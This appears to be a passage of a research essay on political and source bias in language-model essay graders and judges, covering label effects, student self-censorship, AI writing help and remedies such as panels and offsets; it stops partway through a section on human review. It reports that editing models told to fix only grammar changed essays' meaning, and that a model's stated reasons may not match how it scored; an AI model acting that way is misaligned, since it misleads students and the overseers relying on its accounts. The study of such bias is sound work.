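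In one example, Grok 2 had written a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state. DeepSeek Reasoner rated it 85% when the source was given as "a person", explaining that the argument was coherent. When the source was given as "a person from China", the model rated the same statement 0%. It no longer addressed the quality of the argument, and explained instead that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

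An agreement rating can't be read as a grade, because a good grader should often score the two differently. Suppose a student writes, "Sixteen-year-olds should vote because my cousin is sixteen and very clever." A teacher who supports votes at 16 might agree completely with the conclusion but give the essay 1 out of 6, then give a 6 to the best essay in the class despite rejecting its conclusion. If Germani and Spitale's models had been grading, their marks could have stayed the same while their agreement fell by 24 points, or the marks could have fallen further, and we can't tell which from the agreement ratings.

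The high agreement when sources were hidden suggests that these models share many opinions, but it does not show that they would grade fairly. All the statements came from the same four models, which tend to take similar, moderate positions. On healthcare, for example, all four supported universal access and differed over how to provide it. The experiment included no matched set of statements for the opposite view.

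### Where judges see the middle

In some studies, a language model rates a text's political position. *PoliticsBench* used three judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). To check the judges, the researchers gave them a left-leaning response, which scored +50.1 on average, a right-leaning one, which scored −62.3, and a balanced one, which scored +15.5.

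These scores measure a text's political position, not its quality, so a text at −62 is no worse than one at +50. The researchers write that the models "strongly penalize right responses", but the scale doesn't measure penalties. The right-leaning text was further from the balanced one than the left-leaning text was (77.8 points against 34.6), which could mean that the judges rate right-wing views as more extreme or that this particular text was more extreme.

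A judge that rates a balanced text as slightly liberal must have a midpoint to the right of that text, so the rating is not good evidence that the judges lean left. If a rubric gave marks for balance, such a judge might score an essay higher if it leaned a little to the right.

The scoring method may also have produced the result. The judges rated each response on ten traits, five liberal and five conservative. Nuanced pragmatism apparently counted as liberal and moral certainty as conservative. Any balanced text is likely to be nuanced and not very certain, so it would score as somewhat liberal whatever the judges thought of its politics.

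Other models differ in which news they label centrist. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models sorted news into left, centre and right. Gemini was the most likely to label partisan news as centrist, especially on race and LGBT issues. It misclassified left-wing news more often than the other models did, and right-wing news less often, while GPT was better at recognising left-wing news. The researchers infer that Gemini is closer to the right and GPT to the left, but this doesn't follow, because a model can recognise a viewpoint without favouring it.

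Language-model judges agree closely about the political position of texts on some topics and much less on others. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) had three recent models label the stance of texts on six issues, including immigration and climate change. Agreement between pairs of judges was 0.80 to 0.92, out of a possible 1, but on the war between Russia and Ukraine it fell to 0.60 for one set of texts and 0.72 for another. Models can agree less with people than with each other. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three models and three people placed 100 political texts on a left–right scale, and the models' average placements had a correlation of 0.63 with the people's.

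Judges can differ even more on whether a text is neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) had four models rate encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". Each politician had one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, although both had the same articles and definition of neutrality.

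All four judges nevertheless found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, with Grok finding the smallest difference. The judges therefore had different thresholds for calling text biased but ranked the two encyclopedias the same way. LLM essay graders also differ in severity, so they can rank essays similarly but disagree on which ones pass.

The same problem arises when a model judges whether a chatbot is fair. Anthropic's even-handedness test, published in November 2025, compares a chatbot's responses to paired political prompts, using a model to score them. In *Poli-Bias*, which builds on that work, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored how unequally a model had treated two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave each of the seven models tested an average score 1.5 to 2.2 points higher, but ranked them in almost the same order. If a company promised to stay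 below a certain score, whether it kept that promise could therefore depend on the grader.

### Hiding and changing names

*Poli-Bias* also tested whether its judges' scores depended on which countries were named. All seven models had treated countries in a conflict or a tense relationship less equally than fictional or uncontested ones, but a judge biased towards some countries could have produced that pattern. It therefore replaced the country names in a subset of the prompts and responses and had the judges score them again.

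Hiding the names barely changed Claude's scores. The agreement between its scores with and without the names was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when it scored the original texts twice. Hiding the names lowered the scores for real disputes by only 0.20 points more than the scores for fictional countries. At least in this task, Claude seems to have responded mainly to the content of the texts.

That is encouraging, but the judge had a lot of help with this task. Claude saw both responses side by side, had five defined kinds of inconsistency to look for, and had to support each score with quotations. Its score measured how differently the responses treated two countries, not how good either response was. An LLM grader normally sees one essay, with nothing to compare it to.

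Names had a larger effect in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), where models rated how positive or negative Austrian political statements were. They rated the same statement as more positive when it carried the name of a left-wing party, and more negative when it carried the name of a right-wing one. Human coders in an earlier study had responded only to the parties at the two extremes, but the models also responded to those near the centre. Hagendorff cites related research in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. Although neither result concerns the quality of an argument, they suggest that an essay could gain or lose marks because of the parties and news outlets it cites. A test using mirrored pairs should account for this.

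Details about the author can change the quality scores that models give. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) had models review scientific papers and varied what they were told about the authors. Papers received higher ratings when the author came from a prestigious institution, was a senior researcher or had a long list of publications. Some of these changes moved a rejected paper above the acceptance threshold. These scores do measure merit, but the experiment varied the information about the author rather than the paper's argument.

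Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, ran a similar experiment on much newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing quality of four documents on a scale from 0 to 10. Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, had written all four without AI help. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model rated every combination of document and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

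The average effects were small, at around 0.1 or 0.2 points for a filename that named an AI. The effects on particular documents were often larger and went in both directions. The table shows how many points each model added or took off when the filename contained "Chen" instead of "Sergey".

| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
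| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Article on chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Gemini's average ratings were almost the same for the two names, but the name Chen lowered its rating of the book extract by a third of a point and raised its rating of the exam answer by a quarter of a point. The models used only part of the ten-point scale, and all of Gemini's ratings were between 4.2 and 6.8, so a third of a point is a larger difference than it sounds.

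Popov then repeated the experiment with 90 texts that models had written, to check that the pattern did not depend on four unusual documents. All three judges now gave slightly lower scores, by 0.11 to 0.13 points, to texts with an AI's name in the filename than to texts with a person's name. A steady preference for some labels over others accounted for about 18% of the variation due to filenames for Claude, and a little over 60% for the other two models. The rest depended on the combination of label and text.

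How the judge receives the file also affects the score. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the service he used to reach the models removed it from uploaded files. Claude then gave the exam answer 4.25 under Claude's name and 3.56 under no name. In a small follow-up with uploaded files, the answer scored lower under Claude's name (4.49) than under no name (4.77). An audit that submits essays in one way may therefore not predict the scores they would get in a school's software.

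Popov's experiments can't establish whether models react as unevenly to positions as they do to names. He used mostly harmless subjects, such as chess, coffee and sleep, and did not determine whether a judge would score a text on a sensitive subject higher or lower.

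## Do people change what they write when an AI will judge it?

People write differently when they expect an AI to judge them. In experiments, they have written more, relied more on outside help and described themselves in different terms. But none of these experiments asked about politics, so the evidence that LLM graders lead students to hide their opinions is indirect.

### Experiments that vary the evaluator

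For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had 208 people in the United States write captions for 20 images each, including one of a vendor squeezing oranges. They told 103 participants that a graduate student would judge the captions and 105 that ChatGPT would, and neither group knew about the other. Everyone had the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and earned an extra dollar for each caption in the top 30% for its image. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption out of 9, regardless of which judge the writer had expected.

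| Average per caption | Writer expected a person | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions scored 0.10 points higher than the other group with the graduate students, but 0.27 points lower with ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues explain this apparent disagreement by length. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point from the students and 0.5 from ChatGPT. The people who expected ChatGPT wrote 22 more characters on average, which should have raised their grades by about 0.22 points from the students and 0.11 from ChatGPT. Their grades were lower than this from both, so at any given length, both kinds of grader rated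 their captions worse than the other group's, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

That adjustment makes the finding about quality less certain than the finding about length. Random assignment makes the two groups alike overall, but the people who wrote 240 characters for ChatGPT may still differ from those who wrote 240 for a person. Some of them might have stopped at 220 for a human reader. Without the adjustment, the graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, mainly because they liked pasted text and the people writing for ChatGPT pasted twice as often.

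The same share of captions earned a bonus in both groups, so beliefs about which judge was more generous can't explain the differences. Participants said that a high score from a person would make them happier than one from ChatGPT (4.41 versus 4.09 on a five-point scale). Perhaps people take more care over writing that a person will read.

Expecting an AI assessor can also change which qualities people choose to show. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, mostly about applying for jobs or college places, with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI assessor gave themselves an average of 6.00 out of 7 for working analytically and 4.20 for working intuitively, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 among those who expected a person.

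Goergen and colleagues traced this to a belief that AI values analysis above intuition. They asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, and these participants then presented themselves much as they would to a human assessor. Another group wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and then presented themselves as *less* analytical than people who expected a human assessor. Participants had only their own beliefs about what the assessor valued, so its actual preferences made no difference.

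People also described themselves as more analytical when they expected a human assessor, but the shift was less than half as large as with an AI. Participants who expected no assessment rated their analytical approach at 5.42, compared with 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The effect was stronger among younger people, and knowing more about AI did not significantly change it.

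Goergen and colleagues also tested the usual arrangement for LLM graders, in which a person makes the final decision. Participants ranked eight of their own attributes, with lower scores indicating a more analytical self-description. The median score was 18 for an AI assessor, 20 for a human, and 19 when an AI did the early rounds and a human made the final decision, so the human decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

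Neither team tested political views. In the closest result, which was exploratory, Goergen and colleagues found that people who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as less creative, less inclined to take risks and less concerned with ethical and social considerations. A student who plays down those qualities might avoid an unusual position or a moral argument, but describing yourself on a questionnaire is very different from arguing a case in an essay.

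### When a writer hides a view

The theory of chilling effects comes from law. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave it its best-known form in a 1978 article, "Fear, Risk and the First Amendment". Because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive, publishing even lawful speech is risky, and a cautious person may keep quiet. Schauer considered wrongly silencing someone worse than wrongly letting them speak, so he argued that the law should protect slightly more speech than deserves protection, to give cautious people some room for error.

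A student who opposes votes at 16 is in a similar position. The assignment allows either side, but the student can't be certain that the grader will treat both fairly. A simple rule describes the choice. The writer hides the view if

*p* × *L* > *v*

where *p* is the chance, in the writer's own estimate, that the grader penalises the view. *L* is how many marks the penalty would cost compared with arguing the other side, and *v* is how many marks the writer would give up to say what they think. Suppose a student sees a 30% chance of losing 2 points. The expected loss is 0.6 points. If sincerity is worth half a point to this student, the essay will support votes at 16, and if it is worth a whole point, the essay will oppose them.

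Part of *v* is practical, since most people find it easier to argue for something they believe. It also depends on the stakes. Few students would give up two points for their principles on an essay that decides whether they get into university, but many might on a practice essay.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a more elaborate model of the same kind, in which citizens of authoritarian states weigh how likely the authorities are to notice their dissent and how severe the punishment would be. It cites a 2017 survey in which personal legal threats and guaranteed surveillance caused more self-censorship than laws about what the state would tolerate. People risk small acts of dissent because these often go unnoticed. A student knows that the grader will read every essay and is unsure only about how the grader will respond.

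A chilling effect occurs only if fear of a low mark makes a student give up a position that they could have defended well. If a student drops a silly argument because it would lose marks, grading has worked as intended.

The rule doesn't include the grader's actual bias. If enough students think a fair grader is biased, they will shift to one side. If nobody suspects a biased grader, students will lose marks but won't change what they write. The suspicion can also last, because the people who act on it never test it. A student who argues for votes at 16 out of caution and gets a 5 doesn't find out that the opposing essay would also have got a 5. This could help explain why many conservative students fear biased marking by professors, although al-Gharbi (2019), in *Comparing perceived freedom of expression on campus v off*, sees no strong evidence of such marking.

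Writers who hide their views would also distort the grades that researchers study. Suppose a grader takes half a point off every essay against letting 16-year-olds vote, and the less confident opponents respond by switching sides. If the remaining opponents' essays would have averaged half a point more than the other side's without the penalty, both sides will get the same average grade, and the penalty won't show in the data. Mirrored pairs avoid this problem because the researchers decide which side each essay takes.

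### Which way people think chatbots lean

Americans of both parties tend to see chatbots as left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues had more than 10,000 people rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models from seven.

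People perceived a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, they couldn't distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral. They perceived the second-strongest left slant in models from xAI, which advertises its lack of bias, so a company's reputation or marketing may be a poor guide to how people perceive its models' answers.

Newer tests of what models write partly agree with the earlier study. In a 2026 investigation, the Washington Post asked six leading models political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers and that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. But DeepSeek, which people had rated as neutral in the earlier study, was now among the models that leaned left most strongly. The models and questions had changed, and the Post analysed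 the answers directly instead of asking the public how they came across. The public's impression matters more for the decision rule.

In Hall's study, people saw the models' answers as less biased, and trusted them more, when the models were told to be neutral. A school could presumably get the same result by telling an AI grader to write neutral comments. Those comments might reassure students and so reduce self-censorship, even if the scores still favoured one side.

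Participants in that study were not asked whether a left-leaning chatbot would mark down a conservative essay. Many people may think that ChatGPT has opinions but marks fairly, as a good teacher would. Research on trust in AI graders offers only indirect evidence. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students rated human and AI graders about equally on questions that asked for short explanations in plain English. Students in an earlier study, who had to write mathematical proofs, preferred human graders. The researchers suggest that students may trust AI less with complex tasks, and that the option to appeal a mark may have reassured students in the 2026 study. An essay on a disputed question is closer in complexity to a proof than to a short explanation, and its mark is harder to appeal because no answer is plainly right.

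### Who holds back on campus

Surveys of American students show how often they hide opinions from people. *Who remains silent on campus?* (Pedro, 2026) reports the most detailed recent one, a survey of 498 Duke University undergraduates, about 70% of whom placed themselves left of centre. On each of eight topics, including abortion, gun control and Black Lives Matter, the students gave their own position from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most progressive), guessed the average Duke student's position, and said how often they shared their opinion.

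Arcidiacono, Dowd and Lilley (2026), in *What Drives Censorship on College Campuses?*, found that students with moderate views held back the most. These students were less confident of their views or thought the topic less important. Conservatives held back more than liberals. This isn't just because conservatives are quieter people, since the same student was more likely to stay quiet on topics where their views were relatively conservative. Conservatives also reported less self-censorship outside the university, and were far more likely than liberals to say that they feared social exclusion.

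In the decision rule, moderates have a low *v*. They lose little by saying nothing, so even a small risk can keep them quiet. Much of their silence may not be a chilling effect, since someone who stays out of an argument about gun control because they don't much care isn't silent out of fear. The conservatives who fear exclusion fit the definition better, even though they hold back less than the moderates do.

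Students who are assigned an essay also can't stay silent. A moderate student who has to write about votes at 16 might set out both sides without choosing one, or pick whichever side seems safer. If the student's *v* is low, even a faint suspicion of bias would be enough to settle the choice. If so, an LLM grader that students think is biased might most affect those without strong opinions, who probably wouldn't complain.

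The Duke paper appeared in October 2026, but its survey ran from 7 February to 3 March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT (Dolan, 2026, *Moderate students self-censor the most on campus, survey finds*), so the students were almost certainly thinking of classmates and professors rather than AI. Of the 1,398 students invited at random, 37% completed the questionnaire, and others came through a link from a campus research centre. People who dislike talking about politics may have been less likely to take part.

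Only some of students' self-censorship is about grades. FIRE (2024), a free-speech organisation that surveys students every year, reports that 17% of students nationally, and 14% at Duke, say they hide their political beliefs from professors to get a better grade. The Daily Tar Heel (2022) reports that at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, 35% of responses mentioned worries about other students' opinions, 24% about the professor's opinion and 15% about the effect on a grade. All three figures were higher among conservatives.

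A much larger figure often cited in this debate comes from interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the researchers' finding that more than 80% had submitted classwork that misrepresented their views to match a professor's. This is the only one of these figures that is about written work. Shaw (2025), in *Classroom Speech Continues to Be Restrained and Constrained*, warns that the students may not be representative. The researchers also asked a different question from FIRE's. A student who once exaggerated their enthusiasm for a professor's theory in an essay could truthfully say yes to the researchers and still tell FIRE that they don't hide their political beliefs for marks.

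Surveys disagree about whether conservative students censor themselves. A Gallup survey suggested that they don't, but Samuel Abrams, a political scientist quoted in The College Fix's *Scholars say Gallup survey claiming conservative students don't self-censor has defects*, says it was "measuring the wrong thing". The College Fix is a conservative outlet, but the complaint about wording applies to most of these surveys, whatever their results. FIRE's *2027 College Free Speech Rankings* (2026), based on 62,997 students, found that the climate for speech on campus had improved somewhat, though many students still have difficulty discussing controversial topics.

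Applying these numbers to AI grading would be a mistake, because most of the fear is of other people. An LLM grader won't tell classmates what a student wrote or judge the student in later classes. A conservative at Duke who keeps quiet in class might write more freely for an LLM. *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (2024) discusses the spiral of silence, a theory that people with minority opinions keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their opinions seem rarer and silences more people. Most essays stay private, so this effect should be weaker for them, unless a school circulates its top-scoring essays as examples and they all take the same side.

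An LLM grader could increase or reduce self-censorship, and there is no good evidence showing which. Two searches of arXiv for research linking self-censorship to AI grading found nothing relevant, but they could easily have missed work in education journals or news reports.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers would ask students for their positions on several questions, wait about a week, and then have them write an essay on one of those questions. Half would expect a human grader and half an LLM. The researchers would compare the share of students in each group who argued against their earlier position or avoided taking one. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,090 students in each group, ten times as many as Almog and colleagues had.

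### When AI helps with the writing

AI writing tools can change the opinions in an essay even if the writer isn't afraid of anyone. This differs from chilling, but the results are easy to confuse.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to use however they liked. Of the 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 used the model heavily. The share of essays that stayed neutral on the question was nearly 70% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among the other participants.

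The experiment randomised access to the model, but people chose how heavily to use it. Those without a firm view about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let the model write, and they might have produced neutral essays without it. At Duke, too, the moderates tended to be the less confident students. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would remove this problem but dilute any effect of heavy use.

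A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. They had three models revise 86 students' essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's feedback. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions had, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit kept that conclusion but changed the reason to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits, which supported the opposite conclusion. An LLM grader could fairly take marks off that essay for poor reasoning, even though the editing model introduced the mistake.

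The largest study of writing help seems to contradict the finding about neutral essays. In the main experiment of Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political propositions. For each proposition, an AI model also wrote a paragraph based on the writer's rating of the proposition, notes or finished text, and the writer could edit it. More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones the AI had written. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident.

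A difference in design probably explains most of the conflict. Röttger and colleagues gave the model the writer's position and asked for a paragraph expressing it. For the essay on money and happiness, people could ask the model to answer the whole question, and a model that isn't given a position will often discuss both sides. The same tool could therefore make a student with a clear view sound more certain and leave a student without one undecided.

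The two studies also measured different things. Abdulhai and colleagues recorded whether an essay took a side, and which one, while Röttger and colleagues measured how extreme the writer seemed to readers. Someone who moderately supports votes at 16 can sound more extreme in a clearer paragraph without changing sides. Röttger and colleagues compared each person's own writing with the AI version of the same opinion, which is a much stronger design than comparing people who chose to use AI heavily with people who didn't.

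Writers rarely corrected these changes. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, although most disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme. Neither warning writers about the problem nor telling the model to preserve their stance made a reliable difference. Readers also found the AI paragraphs more alike than the human ones on 22 of 29 measures.

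Neither study had people write for a grader. Their relevance to grading depends on a finding by Almog and colleagues, whose participants pasted text about twice as often when they expected ChatGPT to judge them. If students did the same, AI grading would change the opinions in their essays by encouraging them to use AI. The average effect could be tiny. If ten more essays in every hundred were AI-assisted, and each seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, the average would move by less than half a point.

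If students' essays become more alike after their school introduces an LLM grader, the cause could be fear of the grader, or the students could have started using the same writing tool. Essays written by hand in an exam room would help separate these explanations. If those essays also became more alike, writing tools would be a less likely cause.

### One shared grader or many different ones

Some people worry more about a small bias in one widely used LLM grader than about larger biases among thousands of teachers, because the model's bias is in the same direction every time, unlike the teachers' varied biases.

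Suppose half of all teachers take a point off essays against votes at 16, and the other half take a point off essays in favour. A student who doesn't know which kind of teacher will mark the essay expects to lose half a point on either side, and so gains nothing by hiding a view. Now suppose an LLM grades the essays instead and takes 0.3 points off every essay against votes at 16. Over 40 essays, a student on either side would typically lose around 20 points to the teachers, while the LLM would take 12 from an opponent and none from a supporter. Both lose fewer points than before, but the opponent now has a reason to switch sides.

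Students often know their teacher's views. Suppose 100 students support lowering the voting age to 16 and 100 oppose it, both groups are spread evenly among the teachers, and each student would give up at most 0.2 points to be sincere. If they know their teachers' leanings, 50 supporters and 50 opponents hide their views, and the essays still divide 100 to 100. If they know the LLM grader's leaning, 100 students again hide their views, but all of them are opponents, so all 200 essays support the change.

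The studies by Goergen and colleagues give this argument some support. Their participants adapted to AI in the same direction because they shared a belief about it. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) notes that candidates may end up presenting themselves more similarly. Americans of both parties also broadly agree on which way chatbots lean, whereas beliefs about individual teachers vary much more.

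But the argument assumes that the teachers' biases balance, and they may not. If three-quarters of them penalised opponents and a quarter penalised supporters, an opponent who didn't know the teacher would expect to lose half a point by being sincere, compared with 0.3 points under the LLM. Experiments have found little political bias in human marking, so real teachers may be less biased than the ones in this example. In that case the comparison depends mostly on how large the LLM's bias is. If it were 0.1 points, and the students knew that, none of the 200 would hide their views.

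A balance of teachers' views across a country doesn't help much inside one classroom either. A student whose teacher is hostile to their views has the same grader all year, and in the example every essay in that class would take the teacher's side. The teacher would help those students by handing the marking to a less biased model.

It is also unclear how far LLM graders behave like a single grader. Schools use different models and rubrics, companies replace their models often, and the opinions a model expresses can shift with the apparent politics of the person asking. But using models from different companies may not add much variety. In Röttger and colleagues' study, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT nearly always changed readers' impressions of writers in the same direction, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions. That study looked at models helping people write, though,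 and models could differ more as graders.

A shared grader is easier to test than individual teachers. Running 196 mirrored pairs of essays through an LLM takes an afternoon, and the result applies to every school that uses the same model with the same request. Testing a few hundred teachers this way would mean asking each to mark 392 essays about votes at 16, and they would guess the purpose long before they finished.

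## What can reduce the bias, and what do the rules require?

If a test with mirrored pairs shows that an LLM grader favours one side, a school can stop using the grader or try to correct it. Nobody appears to have tried a correction for viewpoint bias in essay grading, so the evidence comes from studies of other grading errors. It suggests that the easiest remedies mostly fix problems other than viewpoint bias.

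### Hiding who wrote the essay

Removing names, school details and filenames stops a model from reacting to them. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's experiment on source labels, suggests running each evaluation twice, once with the source named and once without. A school could do this with a sample of essays to check whether names affect its grader's scores.

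Even when an essay is anonymous, a model may work out something about the writer from the text. Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, quotes Johnson and Zhang's conclusion that GPT-4o predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted an essay's score. Anonymity also doesn't hide the position the essay takes.

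### Separate marks for reasons

A rubric can score the relevance, acceptability and sufficiency of the reasons separately, with no marks for the conclusion. Software then adds up the scores, so the model never gives an overall verdict. Separate scores also make a biased grader easier to diagnose. If mirrored pairs differ only in their acceptability scores, the model is probably rejecting one side's premises.

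However, models may be less accurate when they score several qualities. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* tested five open models on three collections of essays. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a kappa of 0.60 with human scores when it gave each persuasive essay one overall score, but only 0.32 when it scored English learners' essays on six traits. The essays were different, so the number of traits may not be the cause. When scoring several traits, the models usually did better if the prompt named the traits without defining them. But a model told only to score "sufficiency" may also judge the essay's conclusion, which it should ignore.

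The tone of a rubric can also affect scores. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had two models score ten American history essays with the official rubric, a positively worded version and a negatively worded one. Compared with human scores, the average was 0.2 points higher with the positive wording and 1.2 points lower with the negative wording, on a scale from 0 to 6. Ten essays is a very small sample, and a harsher tone need not favour either side. But a rubric that tells a model to look for faults might take more marks from the side whose premises the model is already less likely to accept.

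### Telling the model to ignore the position

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore which side the essay takes. Clear penalties remained after a similar instruction about informal language and grammar, so there is little reason to trust this one without testing it.

The instruction might also change the comments more than the scores. Williamson cites researchers who warn that a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its rating, and may justify a decision that came from a bias.

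A school can check this by running the same mirrored pairs, both sound and flawed, with and without the instruction.

### Panels of different models

A panel averages the scores of several models, preferably from different companies, to reduce the errors that the models don't share. Suppose the models share a bias of 0.4 points towards supporters of votes at 16, and each also has its own bias, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging nine models reduces that standard deviation to 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 but leaves the shared 0.4 points unchanged. A single model's own bias might happen to cancel the shared one, but the panel will almost certainly still favour supporters, usually by between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

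Models may plausibly share a political lean, since most of those researchers have tested lean left. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, a Chinese source label lowered all four models' agreement with statements on international politics, by about 11 points on average, so pooling their ratings would have kept much of the bias. Checking one model's answers against another's, which the University of Zurich also suggests, could have made the bias look like sound judgement. However, the experiment measured agreement with statements, and a panel of models grading writing might behave differently.

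The Cambridge study of psychology essays contains a similar warning. According to the company Student Voice AI, the study's modest figures for matching degree classes came from the models' combined marks, so combining them evidently did not produce reliable grades.

Some schools might use a panel of models to flag essays on which the models disagree. This would miss a bias the models share, because they would tend to agree. Choosing models with opposite biases could work better, but the school would have to measure each model's grading gap between viewpoints on every topic it sets.

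### Correcting scores with an offset

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* proposes a simple correction for graders that are too harsh or too generous. People mark a small set of essays, the model marks the same ones, and the school calculates

offset = average of (LLM score − human score).

The method then subtracts the offset from every later score. For example, Llama 3.1 70B scored English learners' grammar an average of 1.04 points below the human scores on a five-point scale, so the correction would add 1.04 points to each grammar score. The researchers proposed this method but did not test it on new essays.

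They did estimate how many human-marked essays it takes to detect a bias, using the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Take five essays and find the difference between the LLM and human score for each.
2. Draw 10,000 random samples from those five differences, allowing the same one to appear more than once.
3. Calculate the average of each sample, and find the range that holds the middle 95% of these averages.
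4. If the range includes zero, add five essays and repeat. If it doesn't, stop and record the number of essays.

For the English learners' essays, five essays were enough in at least 90% of the combinations of model, trait, prompt and dataset. For American pupils' persuasive essays, the median number needed was 10, but Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric needed 515 in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other because its average error was only 0.05 points.

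These numbers show when a bias becomes detectable, but the offset may still be inaccurate at that point. If the differences between LLM and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, an offset based on five essays has a margin of error of at least 0.7 points. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 246 essays. The procedure can also raise false alarms. If a fair grader's errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, the first five will all have the same sign one time in 16, and the range will then exclude zero. Each further check adds another chance of a false alarm.

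A general offset does nothing about viewpoint bias, because it moves both sides by the same amount:

(*S*for − offset) − (*S*against − offset) = *S*for − *S*against

In this invented example, human markers gave essays from both sides the same average mark, and the school calculated the offset from equal numbers of essays on each side.

| Average score out of 6 | For votes at 16 | Against votes at 16 | Gap |
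|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| LLM grader | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| LLM grader after one general offset | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| LLM grader after an offset for each side | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The general offset doesn't remove the viewpoint bias, even though it makes the LLM's overall average match the human average exactly. Essays against votes at 16 still score 0.6 points lower, and those in favour now score 0.3 points too high.

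### Calibration essays from both sides

The last row of the table requires human-marked essays from both sides, and detecting a gap between sides takes more essays than detecting an overall bias. With the same standard deviation of 0.8, a study needs about 56 essays for an 80% chance of detecting an overall bias of 0.3 points. For the same chance of detecting a 0.3-point gap between the sides, it needs about 112 essays on each side, or four times as many in total.

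The balance of views in the calibration set affects even a general offset. If 80% of the essays in the example had supported voting at 16, the correction would have added 0.52 points instead of 0.7, and the essays opposing it would have averaged 3.52.

However, using a separate offset for each side is a poor way to set real grades. Someone has to decide which side every essay takes, and an essay that takes neither side has no obvious correction. The gap may also change with the topic or after a model update, and the offsets won't remove any bias that the human markers share. Students would have good reason to object if they learned that one side got extra points.

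Balanced calibration essays are more useful for deciding whether to use a grader. A school could also put top-scoring essays from both sides in the prompt, to show the model that either conclusion can earn full marks. That might help, but examples of human marking improved ChatGPT's grades only modestly in Kay and colleagues' study, which did not examine the positions essays took.

### Human review and appeals

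A human reviewer who sees the AI's score first can anchor on it, starting from that score and adjusting too little.

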